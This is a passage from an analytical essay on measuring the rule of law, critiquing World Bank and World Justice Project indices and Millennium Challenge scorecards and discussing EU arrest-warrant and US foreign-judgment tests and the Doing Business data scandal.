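Studies also disagree about whether compliance is associated with income. Gutmann and colleagues conclude that there is no statistical association, but a correlation of 0.26 across thousands of observations, as in their data, would normally count as one. *Economic consequences of respecting and violating constitutions revisited*, by Metelska-Szaniawska, Lewczuk and Mętrak, cites a 2025 study that did find a positive relationship with income per head, though that study mixes short-run and long-run effects.

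### States that promise little

Country B scored better because it promised less. Law acknowledged this feature of his and Versteeg's measure in *Uganda at 50 and the problem of “sham constitutions”* (I-CONnect, 2012), writing that "countries that don't promise much in the first place don't do too badly", however they behave. Sudan scored worst on the measure, followed by Zimbabwe. Uganda wasn't among the worst 25, although a Ugandan law lecturer had just called its constitution "an elaborate farce".

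Law's remark fits a count of broken promises better than it fits the share described above. A state that guarantees only one right has a share of 0, the worst possible score, if it violates that right. If it respects the right, it scores 1, the same as a state that guarantees and respects all 14.

This is partly why Gutmann and colleagues give a missing rule half a mark. The table shows the results of both methods for the 14 rules, again using simple averages.

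| State | Database's coding rule | Law and Versteeg's share |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees 14 rules, respects all 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guarantees 5, respects all 5 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Guarantees 1, respects it | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Guarantees none | 0.50 | No score |
| Guarantees 1, violates it | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Guarantees 14, respects 6 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Guarantees 14, respects none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The half mark stops a state from reaching full marks with one easy promise. But a state that guarantees nothing still scores higher than one that guarantees everything and respects six rules out of 14. The half mark also does not measure conduct. A country with no free-speech clause gets 0.5 for free speech whether its press is lively or its editors are in prison.

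It also lowers the scores of some law-abiding countries considerably. The ECC-project, which built the database, describes Denmark as following its constitution down to the last detail. Yet Denmark's average for the 1950s was 1.11, compared with 1.86 for Costa Rica. The most likely explanation is that Denmark's constitution contains fewer of the 14 rules. Law and Versteeg's share is probably the better measure of formal legality alone, provided that it is reported with the number of rules it is based on.

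Gutmann and colleagues have two further replies. First, they argue that the measure holds officials to a constitution that the country's own citizens, or at least its elite, chose. This is convincing where people had some say, but much less so where a general wrote the constitution. Second, they argue that compliance has some value whatever the rules contain, because it makes the state predictable and its promises credible. This is close to Fuller's case for congruence. Neither reply would satisfy someone with a substantive conception of the rule of law, who would see little merit in a government that abuses its people in ways its constitution openly permits.

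Military regimes have the lowest compliance of any type of regime, even though they, like monarchies, are more likely than party dictatorships to write constitutions that openly omit rights. This suggests that promising little is not an easy way to get a good score.

### The rest of the law

Constitutions contain only a small part of the law that officials have to follow. No constitution sets a thirty-day limit for shop licences, and none of the 14 rules covers customs duties, building permits or pensions. A government could respect all 14 while its clerks routinely ignored the licensing statute. Gutmann and colleagues accept that 14 rules are too few and call for broader indicators. They included V-Dem's direct question in the database as a cross-check, but it also covers only the constitution, and only whether the executive respects it.

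Even for constitutional rules, the measures of text and practice correspond only loosely. The text measure records whether a rule exists, but many constitutions guarantee assembly "subject to law" or allow the government to suspend it in an emergency. If the police refuse a permit on grounds that the constitution allows, V-Dem's experts may still rate assembly as restricted, and the database will count this as a failure to follow the constitution. This could affect the results for 2020, when many governments banned gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic, some with clear constitutional authority.

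The cut-off between compliance and violation can also make a small decline look like a collapse and hide a much larger one. On a five-point scale from 0 to 4, a fall from 3 to 2 changes a rule's coding from full compliance to none. A fall from 2 to 0, which might mean that police went from refusing some demonstrations to shooting at all of them, doesn't change the coding.

For ordinary law, the same method would need a different source of data. A researcher could take the thirty-day limit from the statute and the application and decision dates from the licensing office, then calculate the share of licences issued on time. In the two countries with a sixty-day wait, that share would be close to 0 percent in one and 100 percent in the other. But the dates would come from the office being assessed, and its clerks could improve the figures by stamping each application with the date they started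 work on it instead of the date it arrived.

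## Testing whether the scores measure legality

Researchers have tested the World Justice Project and World Bank scores for content, convergent and discriminant validity. The scores agree very closely with each other, but it is much less clear what they measure.

### What goes into the scores

The table sorts the World Justice Project's 44 sub-factors by subject and adds up their weights in the overall score.

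| Subject | Sub-factors | Share of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence, mixed with other things | 14 | 29.8% |
| Corruption in government, the police and the courts | 6 | 16.1% |
| Crime, conflict and the prevention of crime | 5 | 16.1% |
| Access to justice, and its fairness and speed | 7 | 12.5% |
| Participation, complaints, the right to information and outside checks | 4 | 11.5% |
| Fundamental rights other than due process | 7 | 10.9% |
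| Published laws and government data | 1 | 3.1% |
| Stability | 0 | 0% |

Publicity and congruence together make up about 33 percent of the score. This figure overstates their share, because half of the data used to score published laws concern other government data, and nearly all the congruence items also depend on something besides congruence.

Corruption is the hardest subject to classify. A clerk who demands a bribe for a licence that the shopkeeper is entitled to is breaking the law, so his conduct is a failure of congruence. Counting all six corruption sub-factors would raise the share to 49 percent. But a lazy clerk who ignores the thirty-day limit may never take a bribe, and a minister who gives a contract to a firm that later hires him may have used his office for private gain without breaking any rule.

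The World Bank's Rule of Law dimension also includes much that is not part of formal legality. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, a conference draft from the late 2000s, the political scientist Kurtz and the sociologist Schrank accepted the Bank's definition for the sake of argument and asked what its questions left out or wrongly included.

Their most useful example is property. The Bank counts expropriation against a country, but a government can take property strictly according to law. A US statute, for example, lets prosecutors seize the assets of a suspected criminal enterprise before any conviction. When police evict squatters, the squatters will call the state a threat to property and the landlord will call it a protector, so answers about property rights depend partly on which of them the survey reaches.

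Kurtz and Schrank also objected that the Bank largely left out the inspectors who enforce tax, labour, food and safety law. This gap matters for congruence because many people deal with inspectors more often than with judges. The gap still exists because the Bank counts the World Justice Project's factor on regulatory enforcement under Regulatory Quality rather than Rule of Law.

They found that the Bank had changed its definition of the rule of law twice without explanation. In 1999 it meant respect for the rules that govern dealings between citizens and the state, which is fairly close to congruence. By 2005 it meant the quality of contract enforcement, the police and the courts, and the likelihood of crime. In 2006 the Bank added the extent to which people have confidence in the rules and abide by them. (The 2025 wording is therefore at least the fourth.)

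Kurtz and Schrank suspected that these changes affected the scores. Italy scored 0.97 in 1996, ahead of Greece and South Korea. By 2006 it scored 0.37, well below Botswana and about level with Tunisia, after falling in seven of eight releases. They wondered whether the Bank had shifted its attention from informal relationships, which matter a great deal in Italy, to the police and courts. They did not test this, and they accepted that Italy had real problems. Italy's economy also grew slowly in those years, so the fall might equally reflect respondents' disappointment with the economy.

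### Why the indices agree

In 2017 the legal scholars Mila Versteeg and Tom Ginsburg compared the rule-of-law scores of the World Bank, the World Justice Project, Freedom House and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Capriati (2026) reports their main results in *What is the Rule of Law?* and bases a definition on them.

The World Bank, World Justice Project and Heritage scores all correlated with one another above 0.95. Freedom House's score correlated less strongly, at 0.79 with Heritage's and 0.83 with the World Justice Project's. A single underlying factor explained 92 percent of the variation in the four scores.

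Versteeg and Ginsburg also found that the three similar scores were almost identical to the Corruption Perceptions Index, published by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. The agreement among the three scores would otherwise be strong evidence of convergent validity, meaning that they all measure the rule of law, but their agreement with the corruption index is equally strong evidence that they measure corruption.

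One possible explanation is that the organisations copy each other or use the same sources. Versteeg and Ginsburg doubted that this explained the World Justice Project's scores, because its respondents live in the countries they describe and have probably never seen the other rankings. Their argument is reasonable, although the Bank was already using some of the Project's data.

They suggested instead that all the scores reflect something broader, impartial government. The idea comes from the political scientist Bo Rothstein, who calls officials impartial if they consider nothing about a case or a citizen except what a law or policy has laid down in advance. Corrupt officials fail this test, and so do officials who favour their relatives or punish their opponents. Some direct evidence supports this suggestion. Jan Teorell and colleagues surveyed scholars of public administration online about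 impartiality, and the scholars' answers correlated highly with both the rule-of-law scores and the corruption index.

Rothstein's definition sounds a lot like congruence, but the two come apart in ordinary cases:

| What officials do | Are they impartial? | Which demand fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks issue licences on time only to their relatives | No | Congruence |
| Clerks make everyone wait sixty days when the law allows thirty | Yes | Congruence |
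| Customs officers charge every importer a duty set by an unpublished decree | Yes | Publicity |
| Tax officers charge every firm the current rate, which changes monthly | Yes | Stability |

A measure of impartiality would detect only the first of these failures. If Versteeg and Ginsburg are right, the scores give useful information about favouritism and bribery, but very little about whether people can find out the law or plan around it.

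Capriati goes further and uses the scores to define the rule of law. He assumes that the rule of law is whatever people mean by the term, and looks for that meaning in survey results. He admits that each organisation fixes its own definition before anyone answers a question, and that all of these definitions are substantive, but he argues that the results converge anyway. He thinks respondents have impartiality in mind whatever the questionnaire asks, and concludes that the rule of law is the expectation that there is a government and that it acts impartially.

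This inference is weak. An interviewer can ask a shopkeeper whether a police officer wanted a bribe without mentioning the "rule of law", so her answer doesn't show what she means by the phrase. The scores would also converge if honest police, low crime and published laws tended to occur in the same countries, whatever respondents had in mind. According to Capriati, Teorell and colleagues surveyed academics, so their results aren't evidence about ordinary usage.

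Capriati is more cautious about the link between impartiality and the rule of law. He compares it to the link between moving leaves and wind. Leaves usually move because of wind, but someone may be shaking the branch, and a wall may keep the leaves still in a gale. He accepts that impartiality can likewise exist without the rule of law, and the rule of law without impartiality, but still defends impartiality as a reliable sign of the rule of law. It may be reliable enough for comparing Denmark with Venezuela, but it gives the wrong answer for the sixty-day clerks.

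### How far a correlation of 0.95 goes

The political scientists Jørgen Møller and Svend-Erik Skaaning compared seven rule-of-law measures in 2011 and concluded that researchers cannot generally substitute one for another. The measures rest on different concepts, and the results of research on what causes the rule of law can differ depending on which measure is used.

This conclusion is compatible with Versteeg and Ginsburg's correlations, because a correlation across the whole world depends heavily on the gap between the best and worst countries. If two indices are normally distributed and correlate at 0.95, the correlation falls to about 0.60 among the middle third of countries on one index. Any two sensible indices will rank Norway above Sudan. Their rankings differ for countries with closer scores, such as India and China, and those are the comparisons for which people need an index.

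Random error makes very high correlations harder to interpret. Kurtz and Schrank estimated how much random error the Bank's 1996 Rule of Law scores contained. They drew two random scores for each country from the range around its published score, then correlated the two sets. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the median correlation.

| Assumed size of the errors | All countries | Poorer half of countries |
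|---|---|---|
| As the Bank reported | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 50% larger | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Twice as large | 0.72 | 0.40 |

They considered the larger errors realistic because the Bank's model assumes that its sources make independent mistakes, but some of the sources borrow from each other. Even by the Bank's own figures, the scores for poorer countries were quite noisy. But 1996 was the first year of the indicators, and the Bank has many more sources now.

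The simulation also suggests a check on Versteeg and Ginsburg's result. If two indices make independent errors, the correlation between them can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two indices with a reliability of 0.91 each could correlate at 0.91 at most. A correlation above 0.95 therefore requires either an average reliability above 0.95 or errors that the two indices share. The Bank's recent scores may be that reliable, but the World Justice Project's rely on a few dozen experts per country and are unlikely to be almost free of error. Shared errors probably account for some of the agreement.

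Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack raised similar doubts in 2010 about the World Bank's six scores. They argued that the scores do not measure six distinct things and probably reflect one broad judgement of how well a country is governed. If so, the Rule of Law score measures the quality of government in general rather than law in particular.

High correlations between scores can't show whether the dimensions are distinct, because distinct qualities of government tend to occur together. Showing that they are distinct would require finding cases where the dimensions should differ, such as a state that faithfully publishes its laws but tortures prisoners, and checking whether the scores differ too.

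Kurtz and Schrank pointed out that the Bank had made such checks difficult by putting nearly every available measure of the rule of law into its own score, which leaves few independent measures to compare that score with. The Bank also took the high correlation among its six dimensions as reassuring, though such a correlation is a reason to doubt that they are distinct.

Melissa Thomas wrote that nobody had shown the Worldwide Governance Indicators to have construct validity, meaning that the scores behave as a theory of governance predicts. The Bank's team at the time, Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi, replied in *Response to ‘What do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?’* (2010) that construct validity is not a useful tool for judging the indicators. Even if it were, they said, Thomas had given no evidence that the lack of it had any practical consequence.

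That reply is fair if the user wants a rough ranking of countries by quality of government, because an imprecise concept does little harm there, but it fails if the user wants to know about legality in particular. If the score measures general competence, it would mislead a foreign investor who took a high score to mean that next year's tax law will resemble this year's.

### Business opinion and economic growth

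Kurtz and Schrank's other main criticism is that the Bank's score gives businesspeople too much influence. About two-thirds of the sources that weighed most heavily in it came from investors or firms that advise them, and only one of those sources included any survey of citizens. The balance hasn't changed much, since three of the seven sources that now anchor the Rule of Law dimension are commercial risk raters and one is a survey of executives.

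They ran two tests on Latinobarómetro, a household survey of Latin American countries that the Bank uses. They first compared people's trust in the judiciary and the police, rated from much to none. Controlling for country, businesspeople trusted both less than other people did. They then related being a victim of crime to education, measured on a seven-point scale as a rough stand-in for social class. Each step up the scale multiplied the odds of reporting having been a victim by 1.39, so the odds at the top were about seven times those at the bottom.

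The crime result could mean that better-off people report crimes more readily, or that they own more that is worth stealing. Kurtz and Schrank took it as support for the second explanation because they saw much of Latin America's property crime as poorer people stealing from richer ones. They also cited research showing that people overreport property crime in such surveys, and their regression doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, a survey with more educated respondents will record more crime.

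The result on trust is clearer, but it doesn't show that the country scores are biased. The Bank's model estimates a separate baseline for each source, so if executives rate courts 0.1 lower than other people do, the gap affects the scores only if it varies between countries. In the earlier three-source example, if a risk firm marks one country down by 0.05 because that country's labour inspectors are strict, the firm's reading falls by 0.5 and the country's score by 0.25. Kurtz and Schrank measured the average gap across countries. To show bias in the scores, they would have needed to show that the gap is larger in some countries than in others.

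Kaufmann and colleagues similarly argued that differences between business and other opinions matter only if they change the order of countries. Kurtz and Schrank correctly answered that the Bank publishes scores as well as ranks, so distances between countries matter too. Their answer is compatible with the point about baselines. Neither side could check most of the indicators, because there were no citizen surveys for them.

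There is some evidence that businesspeople's opinions of government don't match their experience of it. In another test, using Afrobarometer data, Kurtz and Schrank found that businesspeople reported better access to public services than other people in their countries but thought less of the government. This suggests measuring congruence by asking companies how long their permits took and whether that was within the legal limit, instead of what they think of the permit office.

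Perceptions may also follow the economy. An executive whose sales are rising may think better of the ministries and courts than one who is laying off staff, though both deal with the same officials. In the *Journal of Politics*, Kurtz and Schrank presented evidence that short-term growth drives perceptions of governance, and argued that there is little convincing evidence that good governance produces growth. The Bank's team, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, disputed the critique in the same issue in *Growth and Governance* (2006). In *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project* (2007), they gathered 11 criticisms from four papers and rejected them all as conceptually wrong or unsupported by evidence.

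The charge is hard to test because growth can also improve government itself. A growing economy brings in tax revenue, which pays for judges and inspectors. Both sides would therefore expect growth to correlate with later scores.

Legality scores are easier to test than scores for governance in general, because some of the facts about legality are on record. An export boom, for example, shouldn't change how many days a ministry takes to print its regulations. If experts rate publication as more timely during a boom, they are right if the delay shortened, but if the dates in the gazette show the same delay as before, their opinion of the economy has affected their opinion of the law.

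In their conference draft, Kurtz and Schrank avoided the problem by testing whether each country's 1996 score predicted its growth from 1997 to 2004, controlling for income, schooling, investment and region. Once they allowed for measurement error, the score didn't predict faster growth. The estimated effect was slightly negative (−0.33), with a 95 percent range from −0.68 to 0.06. They described the model as a simple demonstration of what measurement error does, not a serious theory of growth, so it is weak evidence about whether good law makes countries richer.

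They also warned that a positive result would be ambiguous, because investors who read the same risk reports may put money into the countries that score well. Those countries would then grow whether or not their courts had improved.

### Experts and the public

Formal legality is partly about what ordinary people can know, but the indices mostly ask lawyers whether the law is available.

Researchers could test a country's score for publicised laws by asking 1,000 shopkeepers how long the licensing office has to decide on an application, and comparing their answers with the statute. If only 5 percent knew the limit, a high score would seem doubtful. But people also fail to learn rules that don't interest them, and Fuller requires only that they be able to find out. Asking people who had just applied for a licence would solve most of that problem.

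Knowledge of the law also affects how to interpret the questions that households do answer. The World Justice Project asks, for instance, whether religious minorities can freely and publicly observe their holy days. The answers reflect what respondents see or believe, but don't show whether they know what the law permits. This doesn't matter much for a score of religious freedom, but it matters a lot for congruence, because a ban on a procession might breach the law or faithfully apply it.

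Expert ratings have a different weakness because experts' standards may change over time. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that the recent worldwide decline in expert-based democracy scores may partly reflect growing pessimism among the experts. They found that more factual measures, such as how often governments lose elections, had changed much less. Researchers at V-Dem replied that they found little sign of such a shift in their own experts' ratings.

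The dispute is about democracy, but V-Dem's question on transparent laws is answered by the same kind of expert on the same kind of scale. If experts in general had become more pessimistic, their ratings of how clear and predictable the law is would also fall, even in a country where neither the laws nor the officials had changed. Little and Meng can check democracy ratings against election results, but nobody has a comparable worldwide record of how clear laws are or how predictably they are enforced.

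### Building a formal-legality average

The World Justice Project publishes its sub-factors separately, so anyone who wants a score closer to formal legality can leave out the rest. The simplest step is to remove the factor on fundamental rights. Because the eight factors have equal weights:

score without rights = (8 × overall score − rights score) / 7

This formula limits how far a country's overall score can move, even when its rights score is unknown. The table uses the 2025 scores, and the rights score can be anything from 0 to 1.

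| Country | Overall score | Lowest possible without rights | Highest possible without rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| India | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| China | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Venezuela | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

No rights score could change the order of Denmark, China and Venezuela, but China would overtake India if its rights score were more than about 0.08 below India's. Because the published scores are rounded, the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.16. China's score is very probably lower than India's by more than that, since the factor covers free expression, religion, assembly and labour rights.

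By the same formula, Singapore would overtake a country whose overall score is 0.03 higher only if its rights score were at least 0.24 lower than that country's. Its restrictions on protest and the press could create a gap that large with some of the countries above it, but in many cases the gap would not be much larger.

What remains after this step still includes crime and corruption. A narrower average would use only the sub-factors closest to formal legality: publicised laws for publicity, and for congruence the enforcement of regulations, freedom from improper influence and due process in administrative proceedings. Giving the two demands equal weight:

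legality average = ½ × publicised laws + ½ × the average of the three congruence sub-factors

These four sub-factors make up only 10.6 percent of the overall score, so we can infer very little about them from the overall score. At the index's weights, China's published score of 0.48 could result from an average of 0.60 on these four and 0.47 on the other 40, or from an average of 0.30 on these four and 0.50 on the other 40.

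The next table shows the narrower average for three invented countries. Country A has efficient offices and limited political freedom, B is a one-party state with fairly orderly officials, and C is a free country with weak offices.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Publicised laws | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Enforcement of regulations | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| No improper influence | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
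| Due process in administration | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Average of the three congruence items | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Legality average | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A's score doesn't change, but the average doesn't show that A is much better at applying its laws than at publishing them. B moves from well below C to just above it. A few experts' answers could easily produce B's 0.01 lead, which also depends on the equal weights. If publicity counted for 60 percent, C would be ahead again.

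The average also partly measures something other than law, because open data make up half of the publicised-laws score. B's 0.44 might be the average of 0.28 for open data and 0.60 for the questions about laws. Using only the 0.60 would then raise B's legality average to 0.55. Choosing different sub-factors wouldn't add stability to the average, because the Project doesn't score it.

Singapore and China also show that the scores can miss vague laws, a problem better data wouldn't fix. Singapore's Internal Security Act allows the government to detain people without trial. China's criminal law makes it an offence to "pick quarrels and provoke trouble", which prosecutors have used against critics of the government. Both laws are published and have been in force for decades, and officials who use them may be acting within their terms, so neither law need lower its country's score on publicity,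 stability or congruence. But a citizen who reads them can't tell which conduct will lead to her arrest. Fuller would count this against both countries under clarity, which the legality average measures only through a question about whether local governments explain legal rights in simple terms.

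## Rules that already tie trust in a country's law to scores or reports

Some governments and courts already follow rules for deciding how far to trust another country's legal system. A US aid agency uses scores, including the World Bank's Rule of Law score. Courts in the European Union use written reports and evidence about the individual case when deciding whether to hand over a suspect, as do American courts when deciding whether to enforce a foreign judgment.

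### The Millennium Challenge scorecards

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) is a US government agency that has given large grants, called compacts, to poorer countries since 2004. President George W. Bush wanted it to help countries that were already fairly well governed. To identify them, it publishes a scorecard each year for every country in its income range, with 22 indicators that draw on outside data. Five of the indicators are World Bank governance scores, including Rule of Law.

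According to MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a country passes the scorecard if it passes at least 11 of the 22 indicators, including Personal Freedom (the Bank's Voice and Accountability score, rescaled) and either Control of Corruption or Government Accountability.

For most indicators, including Rule of Law, a country passes if it scores above the median of its income group. In fiscal year 2026 there were three groups: 46 countries with an income per head of up to $2,155, 30 between $2,156 and $4,495, and 29 between $4,496 and $7,855. The agency groups countries by income because richer countries tend to score better.

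MCC (2025) subtracts the median score of a country's income group from the country's own World Bank score, and the country passes if the result is above zero. For example, a country that scores −0.55 on Rule of Law passes with +0.15 in the poorest group, where the median is −0.70. If its income then grows enough to move it into a group with a median of −0.40, the same score gives −0.15 and it fails, although its courts have not changed. About half of each group always fails, however much the whole group improves.

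A country can also do badly on the rule of law and still pass overall, because that indicator isn't compulsory. Liberia passed the 2026 scorecard with passing scores on 12 indicators, though AllAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) lists the rule of law among the country's weak areas.

### Scores near the line

The agency's published criteria make no allowance for margins of error, so a country 0.01 above the median passes and one 0.01 below it fails. Kaufmann and Kraay, two of the creators of the World Bank's indicators, warned against this before the agency opened, in *Governance Indicators, Aid Allocation, and the Millennium Challenge Account* (2002). They estimated the probability that each of the 61 candidate countries with a corruption score truly belonged in the top half. The probability was above 75 percent for 21 countries and below 25 percent for 17. The other 23 could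 have belonged in either half. With only one typical source per country instead of the Bank's combined score, the uncertain group would have grown to 44.

Kaufmann and Kraay recommended a closer look at all borderline countries, including those that narrowly passed. The US government had planned to give special consideration only to countries that narrowly failed, which would have corrected errors that exclude a country but not errors that admit one.

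Dunning, Karver and Kenny (2014), in *Hating on the Hurdle*, found the same problem a decade later. Among the twelve low-income countries nearest the corruption median in fiscal year 2013, six had passed and six had failed, but each country's margin of error included the scores of all the others. Passing Control of Corruption was compulsory at the time, and 28 countries failed on corruption alone between 2004 and 2014, in 85 cases altogether.

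The agency relaxed the rule for fiscal year 2026. The older conditions in the table come from the Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards*.

| | Before fiscal year 2026 | From fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Must pass Control of Corruption | Must pass Control of Corruption or Government Accountability |
| Freedom | Must pass Political Rights or Civil Liberties | Must pass Personal Freedom |
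| Overall | At least half of the indicators | At least 11 of 22 |

A country exactly on the old corruption line had an even chance of failing through error alone. If it is also on the accountability line and the errors are unrelated, its chance of failing is now 25 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because the accountability indicator also relies on corruption data, so the errors are likely to be related. The change also makes it easier for a country with a serious corruption problem to pass.

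The remaining safeguard is the agency's Board, which treats the scorecard as a key factor but can consider other information. MCC's *2026 Country Scorebook* lists the Board's members as five senior officials, including the Secretary of State and the Secretary of the Treasury, and four people from the private sector. They can make allowances for an outdated score or a country that narrowly fails. They can also favour a country for reasons unrelated to its government, since under the criteria they must weigh opportunities for American business and "America First priorities". The Board once chose Georgia even though the country had failed on corruption.

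The agency is still operating, although the Trump administration's cost-cutting office tried to close it in 2025. On 17 December 2025 the Board selected one country, Ecuador, to develop a new compact (Federal Register, 2025). The World Bank data behind that decision mostly covered 2023 and came from the version of the indicators that the Bank had planned to replace on 15 December. On 31 August 2026 the agency began the next round by listing 91 candidate countries.

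Some countries need more than a good score to receive US aid. According to MCC's *Millennium Challenge Corporation Candidate Country Report for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), US law bars most aid to Zimbabwe's central government unless the Secretary of State certifies that the rule of law has been restored, including respect for property ownership. This condition depends on one official's judgement, but it specifies what has to change.

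### The European Union's two-step test

A court in one EU country can use a European Arrest Warrant to have another member state arrest and hand over a suspect or convicted person. The receiving court normally has to comply without reviewing the evidence, because EU law presumes that every member state respects fundamental rights.

In 2018 an Irish judge doubted that presumption. Poland wanted Artur Celmer for drug trafficking, and the European Commission had formally warned the other governments that Polish judges were losing their independence. The Irish court asked the EU Court of Justice whether it still had to surrender him. In *LM* (C-216/18 PPU), the Court of Justice told national courts to proceed in two steps:

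1. **The system.** Decide whether there is a real risk of unfair trials in the other country because its courts lack independence. The evidence has to be objective, reliable, specific and up to date. The Commission's warning counted as particularly relevant.
2. **The person.** Decide whether there are substantial grounds for believing that this person will face that risk, given his situation, the offence and the facts behind the warrant. The court must ask the country that issued the warrant for any information it needs.

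A court may refuse surrender only if it answers yes to both questions. In Celmer's case, the Irish High Court found serious defects in the Polish system but no evidence that his own trial would be unfair. It ordered his surrender, and Ireland's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019.

An Amsterdam court then asked whether it could skip the second step because the situation in Poland had worsened. In *L and P* (C-354/20 PPU), decided in December 2020, the Court of Justice ruled that it could not. Refusing every Polish warrant would let many suspects escape trial. It would also suspend the system for a whole country, a decision that EU law reserves for the heads of state and government.

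The second step makes sense for ordinary crime. A government that pressures judges in cases about elections or newspapers may have no interest in a burglary, and a blanket refusal to surrender suspects would leave the burglar's victims without a trial. But a suspect often can't produce the evidence the second step requires. He may not know which judge will try him, and a minister's phone call to a judge leaves little trace. In 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that a politically influenced procedure for appointing judges wasn't enough by itself to refuse surrender. If such a procedure makes every trial slightly less fair, a suspect can't easily show that his own trial is specially affected.

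Courts must base the first step on current evidence, which is an advantage over an index that can reuse an old household poll. The Commission withdrew its case against Poland in May 2024, after a change of government, so a court that still relied on the original warning would be using outdated evidence.

### American courts and foreign judgments

If a creditor wins a lawsuit in Beijing but the debtor's money is in New York, whether an American court will recognise the judgment depends mostly on state law. Most states have adopted one of two model statutes, from 1962 and 2005. Under both, a court must not recognise a judgment if the foreign judicial system as a whole fails to provide impartial tribunals or procedures compatible with due process.

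In *Shanghai Yongrun v. Xu*, a Chinese investment company asked a New York court in 2020 to enforce a Beijing judgment against a businessman, Maodong Xu, and his company over an investment contract. The trial judge dismissed the case in April 2021. She relied on the US State Department's human rights reports on China for 2018 and 2019 as evidence, which described courts under the influence of the Communist Party. On this reasoning, New York courts could not enforce any Chinese judgment, whether the case was political or commercial.

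An appeals court reversed the decision in March 2022. It pointed out that the reports mainly concerned politically sensitive cases, so they didn't refute the claim that the courts had handled a business dispute fairly. The investor also alleged that the defendants had lawyers, a hearing and a right of appeal in China. The appeals court held that this was enough for the case to continue, but it didn't rule that Chinese courts are impartial.

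The same kind of evidence can be enough when it describes a general collapse of the courts. In *Bridgeway v. Citibank* (2000), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Liberian judgment issued during the country's civil war, relying partly on State Department reports. The reports described courts that were generally open to bribery and political pressure, so there was no reason to think a commercial case would be an exception.

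Under the older statute, a judgment bought from a single corrupt judge in a well-run country is enforceable unless another exception applies, such as fraud by the winning party, while an honest judgment from a badly run country isn't enforceable. The 2005 statute, which New York adopted in June 2021, adds two grounds about the individual case. A court may refuse a judgment if there is substantial doubt about the integrity of the court that gave it, or if the particular proceedings were incompatible with due process.

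An EU court can refuse only if it finds both a failing system and a risk to the person, whereas an American court under the 2005 statute can refuse on either ground. Suppose that 20 percent of a country's cases involve political pressure, that outsiders can detect only half of these, and that everyone agrees the system is failing. The European rule would let through the undetected half, or 10 percent of all cases. The American system-wide ground would block all the cases, including the 80 percent that judges decided honestly.

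Both rules depend on who writes the general evidence. The State Department serves the government's foreign policy, and in August 2025 it issued much shorter human rights reports that left out whole subjects. A lawyer trying to show that a foreign court system has failed may now find less evidence in those reports, even if the courts are as bad as before.

### What happened to Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Local lawyers and accountants answered questions about a standardized hypothetical firm, such as how many procedures and days it would need to register. Most of the data described formal rules and official procedures rather than the experience of a typical firm.

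Governments made the Doing Business ranking a target. In 2012, Vladimir Putin ordered his government by decree to raise Russia from 120th to 20th place by 2018, and it reached 28th in the 2020 edition. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years after its prime minister set a goal of improving its rank. Some of the resulting reforms were useful, but Doing Business covered only Mumbai and Delhi in India, so the country could improve its score without changing anything for shopkeepers elsewhere.

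In a 2015 paper, the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett found little relation between Doing Business figures and the times that firms reported in World Bank surveys. Firms in the same country also reported very different times. Where strict rules are weakly enforced, well-connected firms get quick exceptions and others wait. A ministry that shortens the official procedure may improve its country's rank without improving congruence.

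The second kind of manipulation happened inside the Bank. In 2020 the Bank found irregularities in the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data under pressure from the Bank's leadership, which was then seeking China's support for an increase in the Bank's capital. China ranked 85th in a draft but 78th in the published report, the same as the year before. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, denied putting improper pressure on staff. The Bank published WilmerHale's findings on 16 September 2021 and ended *Doing Business* the same day.

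The Millennium Challenge scorecards used Doing Business data until then, and some current indicators use the Bank's replacement, Business Ready. Unlike its predecessor, Business Ready also includes surveys of firms.

### Are perception data harder to game?

Jiang and colleagues use perception data partly because it stops a government from raising its score just by changing the policies an index tracks. This is a fair answer to what Russia and India did. If a ministry cuts the official time for a licence from thirty days to three but the clerks still take sixty, a lawyer or shopkeeper who deals with the office will notice.

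The argument is weaker when governments conceal misconduct. Dunning and colleagues give the example of Peru, where the head of the intelligence service bribed some 1,600 legislators, judges, television executives and others. Peru's corruption score improved during the bribery, between 1998 and 2000, and dropped sharply only after tapes of it came out in 2000. A government that wants to protect its perception score thus has a reason to hide misconduct and punish those who reveal it. Secret decrees are an obvious case, because surveys can't pick them up.

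Perception data may also be hard to game partly because they respond weakly to anything, including real change. Dunning and colleagues cite economist Benjamin Olken's study of village road projects, which compared missing money with villagers' opinions. When missing spending rose by 10 percent, the probability that a villager perceived corruption rose by only 0.3 percent. In another study they cite, experts estimated what share of people in eight African countries had been victims of corruption in the past year. The experts' average estimate was 52 percent, but only 13 percent of people surveyed said they had been. The experts also ranked the countries badly, placing Niger among the more corrupt although it had the lowest reported rate.

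A government that reforms honestly faces the same difficulty as one that cheats. If it makes its clerks keep to the thirty-day limit and foreign analysts don't notice for five years, its score stays low and it gets no reward. This is a serious fault in a score used as an incentive, but it matters less if the score only has to give a rough idea of a country's institutions.

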